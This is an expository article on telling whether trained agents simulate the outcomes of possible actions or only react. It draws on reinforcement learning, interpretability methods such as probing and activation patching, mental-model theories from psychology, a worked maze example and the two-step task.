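# Testing whether trained agents simulate possible actions or only react

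## Stored responses, simulated outcomes and the tools for telling them apart

An artificial agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. "Agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents*, but engineers have long distinguished two designs. A reactive architecture consists of condition-action rules that turn a stimulus directly into a response. A deliberative architecture holds a representation of the environment and reasons with it. If a programmer wrote the agent by hand, the code shows which design it has. A trained neural network is harder to classify because training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's behaviour earns a good score, without specifying how the network produces that behaviour.

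When an agent turns left at a junction in a maze and reaches the exit, the turn alone doesn't show how the agent chose it. The agent may have computed where each turn would lead before moving, and gone left because that outcome was better. This is internal simulation, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. Or training may have left the agent with a reactive policy, which maps the current input and memory to an action without working out alternatives at the moment of choice.

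The difference matters most when circumstances change. Past behaviour predicts a reactive policy's actions fairly well as long as new situations resemble old ones. An agent that simulates outcomes may find an effective action, whether or not people want it, in a situation unlike any in its record. It may also plan several steps ahead without writing the plan down, so a person reading its output sees only the step it has reached. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, reports that one recent decoding method has proved useful for studying such latent planning.

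### Values, policies and models

Most of the agents in the coming sections learned by reinforcement learning, from rewards instead of examples of correct behaviour. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a numerical reward r. The transition function gives the probability of each new state, given the current state and action. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy, usually with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each further step. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same total if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. A neural network agent may also have a hidden state, a set of internal numbers that it carries from one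 time step to the next as memory.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates these terms with a grid that has a cliff along one edge. The agent loses 100 points for a fall, gains 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every other step. Without discounting, the square next to the goal has a value of 50 for an agent that steps straight onto the goal, the square before it has a value of 49, and so on back towards the start.

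A model-free learner acquires such values, or the policy itself, directly from rewards. Q-learning, the most prominent method, keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action and corrects it after each real step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. When the agent first reaches the goal, only the last action before it gains value. On later visits, the gain spreads backwards until the start square also has a good estimate. From then on, the agent chooses by comparing stored numbers and doesn't need to predict where an action leads.

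A model-based learner estimates the transitions and rewards, which gives it a world model in one sense of the term, a model of how actions change the environment. It can then compute an action's value when needed by adding the predicted reward to the discounted value of the best action in the predicted next state, and computing that value the same way. A rollout is an imagined sequence of actions and resulting states. Decision-time planning means choosing the present action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so planners commonly follow a few promising ones, or stop at a fixed depth and use stored values to estimate the rewards beyond it. In Jensen's simulations, the planner needed less experience than the Q-learner but much more computing time per episode.

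Jensen also moved the goal at the fortieth episode. The planner soon found the new route, while an agent that relied on learned state values could not adjust quickly. The comparison slightly favors the planner, since Jensen gave it the changed rewards. An agent with a successor representation, a stored forecast of the states it tends to visit, also adapted, although it never simulated more than one step. This weakens fast adaptation as evidence of simulation.

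### How an agent learned and what it computes

"Model-free" and "model-based" describe how an agent learned, which doesn't determine what it computes when it acts. An agent trained with model-free methods can simulate outcomes before acting, and one trained with model-based methods can act from stored responses alone.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used purely model-free training to teach a network Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. Sokoban players must push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. The network had a hidden state with the same spatial layout as the board, which it could update several times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of the test levels, and it solved considerably more problems when given extra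 time before its first move. The researchers took a deliberately behaviourist approach, counting generalisation to new levels, learning from little data and benefiting from extra thinking time as signs of planning, regardless of what happened inside the network.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that complex learned heuristics might produce the same signs, and they looked for plans inside a network of this type. Their working definition of planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the plans influence its actions. It does not require an explicit world model, so a model-free agent can qualify.

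Conversely, an agent can learn from a planner but only react when it acts. Dyna, a 1991 architecture, learns a world model and uses imagined experience to train a model-free policy between actions. When the agent acts, it uses only the policy. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this background planning. It produces a cached plan, which is the result of planning stored as a ready response.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess agent that plays without a program to search through possible replies. The researchers had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in positions from ten million human games, then trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to predict the scores. The network rates every legal move, and the agent plays the one with the highest rating.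 It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish under the same time limit, so the training did not transfer all of Stockfish's skill. The experiment rules out only a search program outside the network, so although the agent appears to rate moves from storage without simulating their outcomes, the network's layers might still compute some look-ahead.

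Some agents are designed to both react and plan. *When to Plan* (2026) describes a selector, trained by model-free methods, that either executes the reactive policy's action at once or spends time on a plan of a chosen length, which the agent then carries out to the end. The designers of such an agent can tell which mode produced each action, but doing so for a single trained network requires further tests.

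### What can pass for simulation

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by Melanie Mitchell, presents a scale by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that orders models by the questions they help to answer, using the solar system as an example. A lookup table holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows the planets' relative positions at different points in their orbits. Only a simulator can help with a counterfactual question, such as how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

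A lookup table is the easiest rival explanation to rule out, because it cannot answer a question outside its list. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network solved 95.4 per cent of their chess puzzles, though only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in the training data.

Heuristics, or rules of thumb, are harder to rule out because they do extend to new cases. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and had learned the rule that a ruler in the picture indicates malignancy, and another that played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. A large enough collection of such rules can look like knowledge of a whole domain. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports on a language model that gave nearly perfect driving directions in Manhattan. When the researchers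 blocked one per cent of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, which is evidence against a consistent internal street map. However, such failures do not by themselves show that an agent only reacts, because an agent that simulates outcomes with a faulty model also fails.

A cached plan is harder to detect from outside, because the stored responses came from real planning and are just as good. It should become detectable where the environment differs from anything the planner or the training covered. In a game as large as chess, though, the network has already generalised well beyond its examples, so the experimenter has to guess how far an agent could generalise from stored responses alone.

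The last rival explanation is that the agent represents only the present state. It has a world model in that sense, but it does not compute how the state would change. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* discusses a transformer for the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the board position from its internal activations with about 98 per cent accuracy. A network may update such a record after each move without ever working out the result of a move that no one has made.

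### Probes, patching, steering and ablation

Behaviour rarely distinguishes between all these rival explanations, so researchers also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A small vision network shows how two of their tools work. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black squares and bars in simple images. The transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector of activations, called a token, for each patch. It combines information from the whole image in one additional token, which it uses to produce the answer.

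A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations. Huang and Chang trained linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the total count from a single token. The probes did badly in the early layers, but by the middle layers a probe on the summary token was right more than 90 per cent of the time. A more powerful probe gives weaker evidence, since it may compute the property itself from related information in the activations. This is a concern for the Othello result, where linear probes had done poorly and the 98 per cent came from nonlinear ones. As a baseline, a researcher can train the same probe on random labels or, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, on the raw input, and compare the scores.

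Activation patching copies part of the activations from one run of the network into another and measures the effect on the output. In Huang and Chang's test, the network answered 2 for an image with a square and a bar, and 1 for the same image without the bar. They copied the activations at the bar's position from the first run into the second. Doing this in the early layers changed the answer from 1 to 2.

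Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. For example, a researcher can average a language model's activations over requests it refuses, subtract the average over requests it answers, and add the difference to the activations while the model processes a new request. According to Barez and colleagues, intervening on this refusal direction can strongly change the model's tendency to refuse.

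Ablation removes a component or sets it to zero. Some language models contain "induction heads", components that continue repeated patterns. After the sequence A B C A B, for example, they favour C. When researchers ablated these heads in a small model, the model became worse at learning from the preceding text.

These interventions also have weaknesses. A steering direction may fail on a different kind of input, or affect several features at once. Ablating a component may have no effect even if the network normally uses it, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

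### Why decoding does not show use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. A label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model assigns its two candidate answers the scores 0 and Z − 2. The second score is −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model gives the first answer every time. Yet anyone who reads the second score can recover Z perfectly.

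Huang and Chang found the same gap in their trained network. In the final layers, probes read the count from the tokens of individual objects with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the summary token from the middle layers on, but patching it had an effect only near the end. In the middle layers, by contrast, when they patched the token of the square, which appears in both images, from the two-object run into the one-object run, the answer rose to 2, although probes could recover little of the count from such tokens. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a state has no effect on the answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but all the tests used one network on a toy task.

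A more direct test, amnesic probing, deletes what the probe found and measures how performance changes. If a linear probe uses the direction w, the method replaces the activations h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which has no component along w. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that work with this method showed that a property's probe accuracy need not match its importance for the task. A drop in performance is hard to interpret unless the deletion is complete and spares unrelated information.

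A probe that decodes where a maze agent will stand in five steps does not by itself show that the agent imagined that square. A reactive policy can also make the path predictable from the agent's present position, so the probe, rather than the agent, may be computing the future position. Patching or steering can show that the decoded state influences the agent's action, but that state could still belong to a cached plan. To rule this out, an experimenter needs to change one represented step in a situation that training did not cover and find that the later steps change to fit. This is one of five conditions that follow from accounts of mental models.

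## What accounts of mental models require of a simulation

The conditions come from psychology and philosophy, starting with the idea that thinking works on a model of the world. *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943) divides prediction into three steps. A person translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them by reasoning, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will hold a train follows these steps and gets much the same answer as someone who builds the bridge and drives a train over it.

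Craik's example of a mechanical model was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combined oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rose and fell as the tide would. Although it looked nothing like the sea, Craik called it a model because it had a similar "relation-structure" to the tide, meaning that it worked in the same way as the tide in the respects that mattered at the time. He suggested that patterns of nervous excitation in the brain form models of this kind. An organism with such a model can "try out various alternatives", choose the best one and react to situations before they arise.

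Craik wrote that the model should cover the organism's "own possible actions" as well as external reality. The tide predictor represents future tides, but it has no actions of its own to represent. Craik also explained how a brain could represent situations it had never met. Someone piling up bricks eventually runs out of them, or the pile falls over, but a nervous system only has to combine patterns of excitation, so it can represent combinations that nobody could build. His example of animals representing danger before it comes is weaker, because an animal can do this by learning that one event usually follows another, without working out what its own actions would lead to.

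### Reasoning with possibilities

Most researchers assumed that people reason with something like the rules of formal logic until Philip Johnson-Laird published *Mental Models* in 1983. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) describes his alternative, in which people build a model of each possibility that fits what they know and look for conclusions that hold in all the models. The structure of a model matches the structure of the situation. Suppose someone learns that B stands somewhere to the right of A, and C somewhere to the right of B, with D placed in front of A and E in front of C. Anyone who imagines this layout can see that D is left of E, but a formal proof first has to establish that A is left of C. If E is in front of B instead, the proof is shorter, but experiments found no reliable difference in difficulty. The inference became much harder when the description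 fitted two different layouts.

Some conclusions require a person to reason from an earlier conclusion. In one example, Anne loves Beth, and everyone loves anyone who loves someone. Most people realise that everyone loves Anne, but most deny that Charles, another member of the group, loves Diana, because reaching that conclusion requires using the rule a second time. Everyone loves Anne, so everyone loves someone, and therefore everyone loves everyone. Johnson-Laird's explanation is that intuitive reasoning builds a single model and cannot hold intermediate conclusions, whereas deliberate reasoning can. Predicting an outcome and predicting what follows from it may therefore be separate abilities.

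According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the theory, people who simulate a sequence of events take longer to infer something about a late event than about an early one. In *Mental simulation and the construction of informal algorithms*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird asked people who were not programmers to rearrange railway carriages and then devise general procedures for doing so. Their performance fitted the hypothesis that they simulated the moves. Such evidence is hard to apply to a neural network, which may use the same amount of computation for every decision, however far ahead it looks.

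### Testing an action before taking it

Johnson-Laird's theory concerns reasoning in general, and a person can reason about Anne and Beth without taking any action. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, connects internal models to action through a sequence of imaginary creatures. Darwinian creatures adapt only by natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards, much as a Q-learner does. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, reject bad actions before trying them. To do this, they need an "inner environment" that tends to favour the actions the real world would reward. It must contain a lot of information about the outer world, but it needn't reproduce physical properties such as the heat of a stove.

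Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that Dennett sometimes set the standard for Popperian creatures too low, counting any creature, including fish, that uses any information from its environment to filter the actions it tries. Classical conditioning also provides such a filter. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food and could prepare for food when they heard it, without comparing the consequences of different actions. Godfrey-Smith requires an internal assessor of consequences that the animal can run "offline", meaning without performing the action. People have one, and some mammals and birds may too, though he does not think this is clear.

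Godfrey-Smith also separates this ability from causal knowledge. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. If it only learns associations, it will expect fruit the next time the wind blows, but if it reasons causally, it may realise that it could shake the branch itself. New Caledonian crows failed a test of this kind that two-year-old children passed. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether an animal could have such causal knowledge without running offline experiments. If it could, showing that an agent has learned what its actions cause would not be enough to show that it simulates them.

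Dennett thought that experimenters could often tell the underlying designs apart without looking inside. A child could copy a weaverbird's nest by the same series of steps, and films of the two would seem to show the same process. Dennett suggested watching how each responds to abnormal obstacles and opportunities. In his favourite example, a researcher played recordings of running water to beavers, which plastered the loudspeakers with mud. This is good evidence that the sound triggers the building, though it doesn't show whether beavers simulate anything in other situations.

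### Two senses of "decoupled"

An offline test needs representations that are in some way decoupled from what the animal is seeing and doing. Researchers use "decoupled" for two different properties.

One requirement is that the representation not depend on the present stimulus. In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors distinguished cued from detached representations. A cued representation stands for something in the current situation or something that a recent situation brought to mind, while a detached representation depends on neither. Gärdenfors's example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill to break off a twig and strip its leaves. The chimpanzee seems to represent a tool that doesn't exist yet and its use somewhere else.

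Rick Grush's emulation theory (2004) describes a mechanism that could produce such representations. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to an emulator, an internal model that predicts the resulting sensations. During a movement, these predictions help compensate for slow feedback from the body. If the brain holds back the movement but keeps the emulator running, the result is imagery. Grush argued that motor commands alone could not produce this imagery, because a sequence of commands doesn't specify what the movement would feel like, so something has to convert the commands into predicted sensations.

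In Germund Hesslow's 2002 simulation theory, the brain simulates actions using its ordinary motor and sensory areas. Hesslow assumed that the brain can activate its motor areas without moving the body and its sensory areas without an outside stimulus. Through learned associations, a suppressed action can then evoke the sensations that would normally follow it. These sensations can prompt another suppressed action, and so on.

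Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), calls a representation "decoupled" when it is not tied to one particular response. A cockroach that runs when it feels a puff of air detects a predator in a sense, but its internal state only makes it run. Another animal may keep track of where the predator is and use that to hide, choose a different path or warn others. Its representation is decoupled in Sterelny's sense even while the animal is looking at the predator.

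Either property can occur without the other. A robot with a stored route represents places it can't see, but the route may only produce one series of turns. A map of the visible room can guide many different actions, although it represents only what is present. Simulation requires freedom from the present stimulus because an agent can't perceive the outcome of an action it hasn't taken. Sterelny's property matters when the agent chooses, because if an imagined outcome always triggers the same response, the agent has nothing to evaluate.

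### "What if I do this?" and "what if I had done that?"

"Counterfactual" also covers two kinds of question. Before a coin toss, someone might ask the hypothetical question "what if I bet on heads?", and the chance of winning is one half. If they don't bet and the coin lands on heads, they can ask the strict counterfactual question "what if I had bet?" They would certainly have won, because betting would not have changed how the coin landed.

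An agent answers the hypothetical by applying its transition function to the present state and a possible action. For the strict counterfactual, it has to return to an earlier state, substitute a different action, and work forward again, keeping whatever that action would not have changed. In a game without chance or hidden information, such as Sokoban, one transition function can answer both questions if the agent can recover the earlier position. If chance plays a part, the agent also has to infer how the chance events turned out from what happened to answer the counterfactual.

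Johnson-Laird et al. (2024) argue that people check the truth of assertions against both facts and "possibilities that did not occur". But an agent can plan using only possibilities that could still occur, so an experiment that finds an agent working out future moves doesn't show that it can reconsider past ones.

### Five conditions

None of these authors proposes the following list. It combines their accounts into conditions that an experimenter can test separately.

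1. Decoupling: the internal state can represent a situation or action that the agent is neither perceiving nor carrying out. Gärdenfors's detached representations meet this condition, and so do the imagined sensations in Grush's and Hesslow's theories.
2. Action dependence: the represented outcome changes with the represented action as it would in the environment. Craik's model of possible actions and Grush's emulator both require this, as does Godfrey-Smith's assessor of consequences.
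3. Chaining: one represented outcome serves as the starting point for the next, including in new combinations. This is Hesslow's series of suppressed actions and sensations. Johnson-Laird's work on consequences of consequences also supports it.
4. Manipulability: changing one represented step changes the later represented steps in a coherent way. Craik comes closest to this condition, because in a working model the later states result from the earlier ones. He did not propose altering a state to check.
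5. Use in choice: the agent's action depends causally on the represented outcomes and their evaluation. Craik's organism picks the best alternative, and Dennett's Popperian creatures discard bad ones.

The conditions support different parts of the claim that an agent simulates. An agent that meets only the first two can predict the result of a single action. With chaining, it can produce a rollout, but the rollout might not influence what the agent does. Only use in choice makes the rollout part of decision-time planning. Manipulability helps rule out a stored sequence that only looks like a rollout. Bush and colleagues' three-part definition of planning overlaps most with use in choice. So do definitions of latent planning in language models, which require a represented future word to shape the words before it.

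The list doesn't require an accurate model. Craik expected every working model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. The list also doesn't require consciousness, although Hesslow offered his theory as an account of conscious thought.

### A formal definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a more exact definition, but only of a model that represents states. Let W be the world, X the network's input, Z its activations at some layer and Y its output. An observation function α converts the state of the world into input. The first part of the network, f₁, converts the input into activations, and the second part, f₂, converts the activations into output:

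W → X → Z → Y

A world model is a simpler space M with two maps leading into it, φ from the world and g from the activations. The activations contain the model if both routes give the same result for every state w of the world:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Li and colleagues' example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. W is the real living room, and M is a floor plan with the robot's state marked on it. Someone in the room can work out that state by looking at the robot, which corresponds to φ. A researcher can also try to read the state from the network's activations using g, which is usually a probe. If the two answers agree, or nearly agree in practice, the activations contain the floor-plan model.

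The definition would be empty if φ and g could be any functions, because a researcher could pick an arbitrary g and define φ as whatever g returned. Li and colleagues therefore restrict both to simple functions. They often take g to be linear, and φ may be a judgement that a person can make quickly, such as whether a review is positive.

Even so, a world model may be trivial because it was already in the input. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function can compute it directly from the input X. Statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some geographical facts, so finding a linear map of the world inside a language model doesn't prove that the network did much to build it. One check is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a probe can still recover the world model.

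The required output can also make a model trivial. A network trained to judge the sentiment of a text will naturally represent sentiment. Li and colleagues call a model "emergent" if it cannot be computed from the required output, Y, with a simple function. They add a causal test and illustrate it with a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single neuron in this network that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

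Good performance is not enough on this definition. A program could predict the next position in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves, and Li and colleagues see little use in saying that it has a model of the game. However, they leave the effects of actions to future work. One natural extension would add an internal transition function T_M, alongside the real transition function T_W:

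T_M(φ(w), a) ≈ φ(T_W(w, a))

The left side of the equation is the state the model reaches after a represented action a. The right side is the model of the state the world reaches after the real action. The equation expresses action dependence, and applying T_M to its own output gives chaining. The network itself must compute T_M, so it is not enough for a researcher to decode the present state and compute T_M from it.

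In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) compares maps, orreries and simulators by how much work they leave to their users. The owner of an orrery can find the next eclipse by turning a crank. But the orbits are built in, so the owner would have to take the orrery apart, calculate new orbits and rebuild it to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. A full physical simulation can calculate those orbits from the new starting positions. Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree. He places the language models of 2024 somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate ordinary text, and thinks they might move further along this scale with tools or written intermediate steps.

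Li and colleagues' definition covers Andreas's maps. An agent that can chain outcomes, but only in the environment it trained in, is more like an orrery. Mitchell also asks, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, who uses the model. A person reads a map or turns an orrery's crank, but inside a network, another part of the network has to use the model. An experimenter therefore needs to test separately whether the agent has a model and whether the agent uses it to choose actions.

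### Two programs in one maze

Both programs in this example play in a ring of eight squares around a pillar:

```
1  2  3
8  ■  4
7  6  5
```

The agent starts at square 1 and the exit is square 4. Each move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the exit adds 10. The route through squares 2 and 3 takes three moves and scores 7 points, while the route through squares 8, 7, 6 and 5 takes five moves and scores 5 points.

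One program is a lookup table with a move for each square: east at 1 and 2, south at 3, and so on. The other is a tree search with a list of the open passages. Before each move, it follows every route from its present square, without visiting a square twice, until it reaches the exit or gets stuck. It then takes the first move of the best route. From square 8, both routes take four moves, and both programs go south. The programs make the same move from every square, so observing their moves in this maze cannot distinguish them.

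Now suppose a wall goes up between 2 and 3, and both programs receive the new layout before they start. The search finds that the route through 2 is closed and goes south. The table has no entry that uses the new layout, so it goes east to 2 and keeps pushing against the wall. Without the new layout, the search would also have gone to 2.

A bigger table could pass this test. The ring has eight passages, each open or closed, so there are 256 layouts. With seven squares to move from, a table of 1,792 entries could match the search in every layout. With 40 passages there would be more than a trillion layouts, too many to store one by one in practice. But a trained network can generalise, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each layout.

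A rule that forbids an action may also fail to distinguish the programs if the action is the next move. Suppose the table stores a score for each move instead of a single best move. If a rule forbids going east from 1, this table takes its second choice, south, and reaches the exit just as the search does. A rule against moving from 3 to 4 is a better test because that move comes later. The search goes south at once, but the table goes east because its stored score for that move is still 7. At 3 it turns back west, at 2 it goes east again, and it never reaches the exit.

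An experimenter can also edit the search while it runs. At square 1, the search simulates going east twice and arriving at 3. If the experimenter changes this simulated square to 8, the search continues through 7, 6 and 5 to the exit. The route now takes six moves and scores 4, which is less than the 5 for going south, so the agent goes south. If the experimenter changes the 3 to a 6 instead, the search continues through 5 to the exit. This route scores 6, so the agent still goes east. Both edits change the later steps of the search, but only one changes the action, so an unchanged action doesn't show that an edit had no effect on the search.

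The conditions make these predictions for a program that simulates from square 1:

| Condition | New wall between 2 and 3 | Rule against moving from 3 to 4 | Imagined square 3 changed to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Represents the agent at 2 before it gets there | Represents the agent at 3 before it gets there | Represents the agent at 8 while it stands at 1 |
| Action dependence | East from 2 no longer leads to 3 | South from 3 is no longer an option; west still leads to 2 | South now leads to 7 instead of 4 |
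| Chaining | The route through 2 stops there; the other still reaches 4 | The route through 2 continues to 3 and stops | The route continues from 8, square by square |
| Manipulability | No test, because only the input changes | No test, because only the input changes | 7, 6, 5, 4 replace 4 as the later squares |
| Use in choice | Goes south | Goes south | Goes south |

The simple table contains no imagined square to edit. An experimenter could change its entry for square 3, but this wouldn't affect what the agent does at square 1. A table with a stored route is easier to mistake for a simulation. At square 1 it might hold the list "2, 3, 4", which represents squares the agent hasn't reached. If the experimenter replaces the 3 with an 8, the list becomes "2, 8, 4", even though no passage joins square 8 to square 4. This cached plan meets the decoupling condition but not the manipulability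 condition.

Editing a score is less informative. If the experimenter lowers the score for going east from 7 to 3, the agent that searches and the agent that looks up stored scores in a table both go south. The edit shows that the score affects the choice, but not whether the score came from a simulation or from storage.

### Where simulation shades into heuristics

These programs are easy to classify because someone designed them to differ. A sceptic may reply that real minds and trained networks use so many shortcuts that no clear boundary separates simulation from a large set of heuristics. Psychologists have had a similar debate about intuitive physics, people's everyday ability to predict how objects will move.

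The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics* entry describes a "mental game engine", an account that became influential in the 2010s. On this account, people convert what they see into a representation of physical objects and advance it step by step to predict what will happen next. Its proponents compare this process to the software behind video games, which only approximates real physics. Supporters of Johnson-Laird's theory reject the comparison. *What are mental models?* argues that a physics engine cannot directly represent negation or alternatives, such as the thought that a ball is either in the box or under it.

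People also make errors that a straightforward simulation should not produce. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues reported in 2020 that people sometimes judge two physical events together to be more likely than one of them alone. If people estimated these chances by running a simulation many times, this couldn't happen, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. Ilona Bass and colleagues replied in 2021 that people may simulate only some of the objects in a scene, which can explain the error. This defence is reasonable, but the more shortcuts a simulation may take, the fewer errors count as evidence against it.

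Language models pose the same problem. Andreas describes a test in which a model read instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. A linear probe recovered the state of a beaker about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for assuming that nothing ever changed. Simple rules about which words had appeared together did nearly as well as the probe. Andreas thinks there may be no hard line between a very good model of such word relations and a simulator. Li and colleagues note that the Othello network uses brittle heuristics to predict moves even though it has a model of the board.

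Whether a heuristic is part of a simulation depends on what it does in the computation. A rule that predicts that a leaning tower will fall can be one step of a simulation, if the agent uses the predicted fall to work out what happens next. A rule that goes directly from the sight of a leaning tower to stepping back is part of a reactive policy. Only the first rule can contribute to action dependence and chaining, because it predicts an outcome. The boundary is still not sharp, since an agent may simulate in some situations and react in others, or simulate a few steps and then rely on stored values.

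A mixed program in the maze shows how such an agent could mislead an experimenter. The program searches two moves ahead and adds a stored score for the square it reaches. If a wall goes up between squares 3 and 4, the search from square 1 reaches 3 and adds the old score of 9, so the program goes east to 2. From there the search finds the wall, and the program turns back. At 1 the wall is again too far away to detect, so the program keeps moving back and forth between the two squares. It fails much as a lookup table would, although it simulates correctly before every move.

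## The two-step task and other tests of behaviour

Psychologists who studied rats could not directly change what a rat imagined, so they tried to tell from behaviour alone whether it was using a stored response or simulating outcomes. Researchers later adapted several of their tests for artificial agents.

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put each rat in a maze once a day. Rats that found food at the end from the first day made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found food went on making many. A third group found food only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure drawn from their data, shows this group's errors falling sharply on day 12. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats then did as well as those that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without reward, but did not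 use this knowledge until they had a reason to. Tolman called this latent learning.

A Q-learner rewarded only with food could not do the same. If its estimates start at zero, they stay there for ten days, and the first meal raises only the value of the last move before it. So the rats must have stored something other than the values of their actions. It could have been a model that they ran forward from the start of the maze, but a stored forecast of which places tend to follow which would also have been enough.

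Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts because of the particular outcome it expects. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, which put them off this food. When these rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, they pressed it less than rats without the aversion. The test had to be run without pellets because the rats could otherwise have learned from direct experience that pressing now had a bad result.

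A rat might also press less because it has lost interest in food generally. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a design with two levers that avoids this problem. Each lever gives pellets of a different flavour, and the experimenter pairs only one flavour with illness. A rat that represents what each lever produces should now prefer the lever that gives the other flavour. A rat that has only stored a value for each press should treat the levers alike, because neither press has ever had a bad outcome. Animals tend to pass early in training but can fail after long practice, which researchers have interpreted as a shift to model-free habits. Passing requires action dependence and use in choice, but the rat never has to predict more than one step ahead. Each rat also makes only a few informative choices before it learns that the levers have stopped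 giving pellets.

### How the two-step task works

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that produces informative trials throughout a session. At the first stage, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to state a on 70 per cent of trials and to state b on the other 30 per cent, and choosing B does the reverse. In either state, the person chooses between two more symbols and wins money or nothing. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the person has to keep learning. The transition probabilities stay the same, and the person knows this.

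The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose for simplicity that each second-stage state has a single value, and that both values are 0.5. A person chooses A, lands in state b against the odds, and wins. This raises the value of b to 0.6. A planner computes the value of each first-stage choice from the transition probabilities:

Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

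The planner therefore switches to B, the choice that usually leads to b. A model-free learner instead credits the action it took. With the same learning rate, the stored value of A rises from 0.5 to 0.6, B stays at 0.5, and the learner repeats A. The same calculation gives predictions for all four kinds of trial:

| After choosing A | Planner's values for A and B | Planner | Model-free values for A and B | Model-free learner |
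|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | 0.57, 0.53 | Repeats | 0.6, 0.5 | Repeats |
| Rare transition, win | 0.53, 0.57 | Switches | 0.6, 0.5 | Repeats |
| Usual transition, no win | 0.43, 0.47 | Switches | 0.4, 0.5 | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | 0.47, 0.43 | Repeats | 0.4, 0.5 | Switches |

A win makes a model-free learner more likely to repeat its first-stage choice, whichever transition preceded it. A planner is more likely to repeat the choice if the win followed a common transition but less likely if it followed a rare one, so reward and transition interact statistically in its choices.

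The 17 participants showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat a choice overall, but the effect also depended on the transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid model that weights the planner's values by w and the model-free values by 1 − w. The median w was 0.39, so the model-free values had somewhat more influence. Even the behaviour attributed to the planner may not come from planning at the moment of choice. Daw and colleagues suggested that a model-free system in the brain might learn from a planner's predictions and cache the resulting plan.

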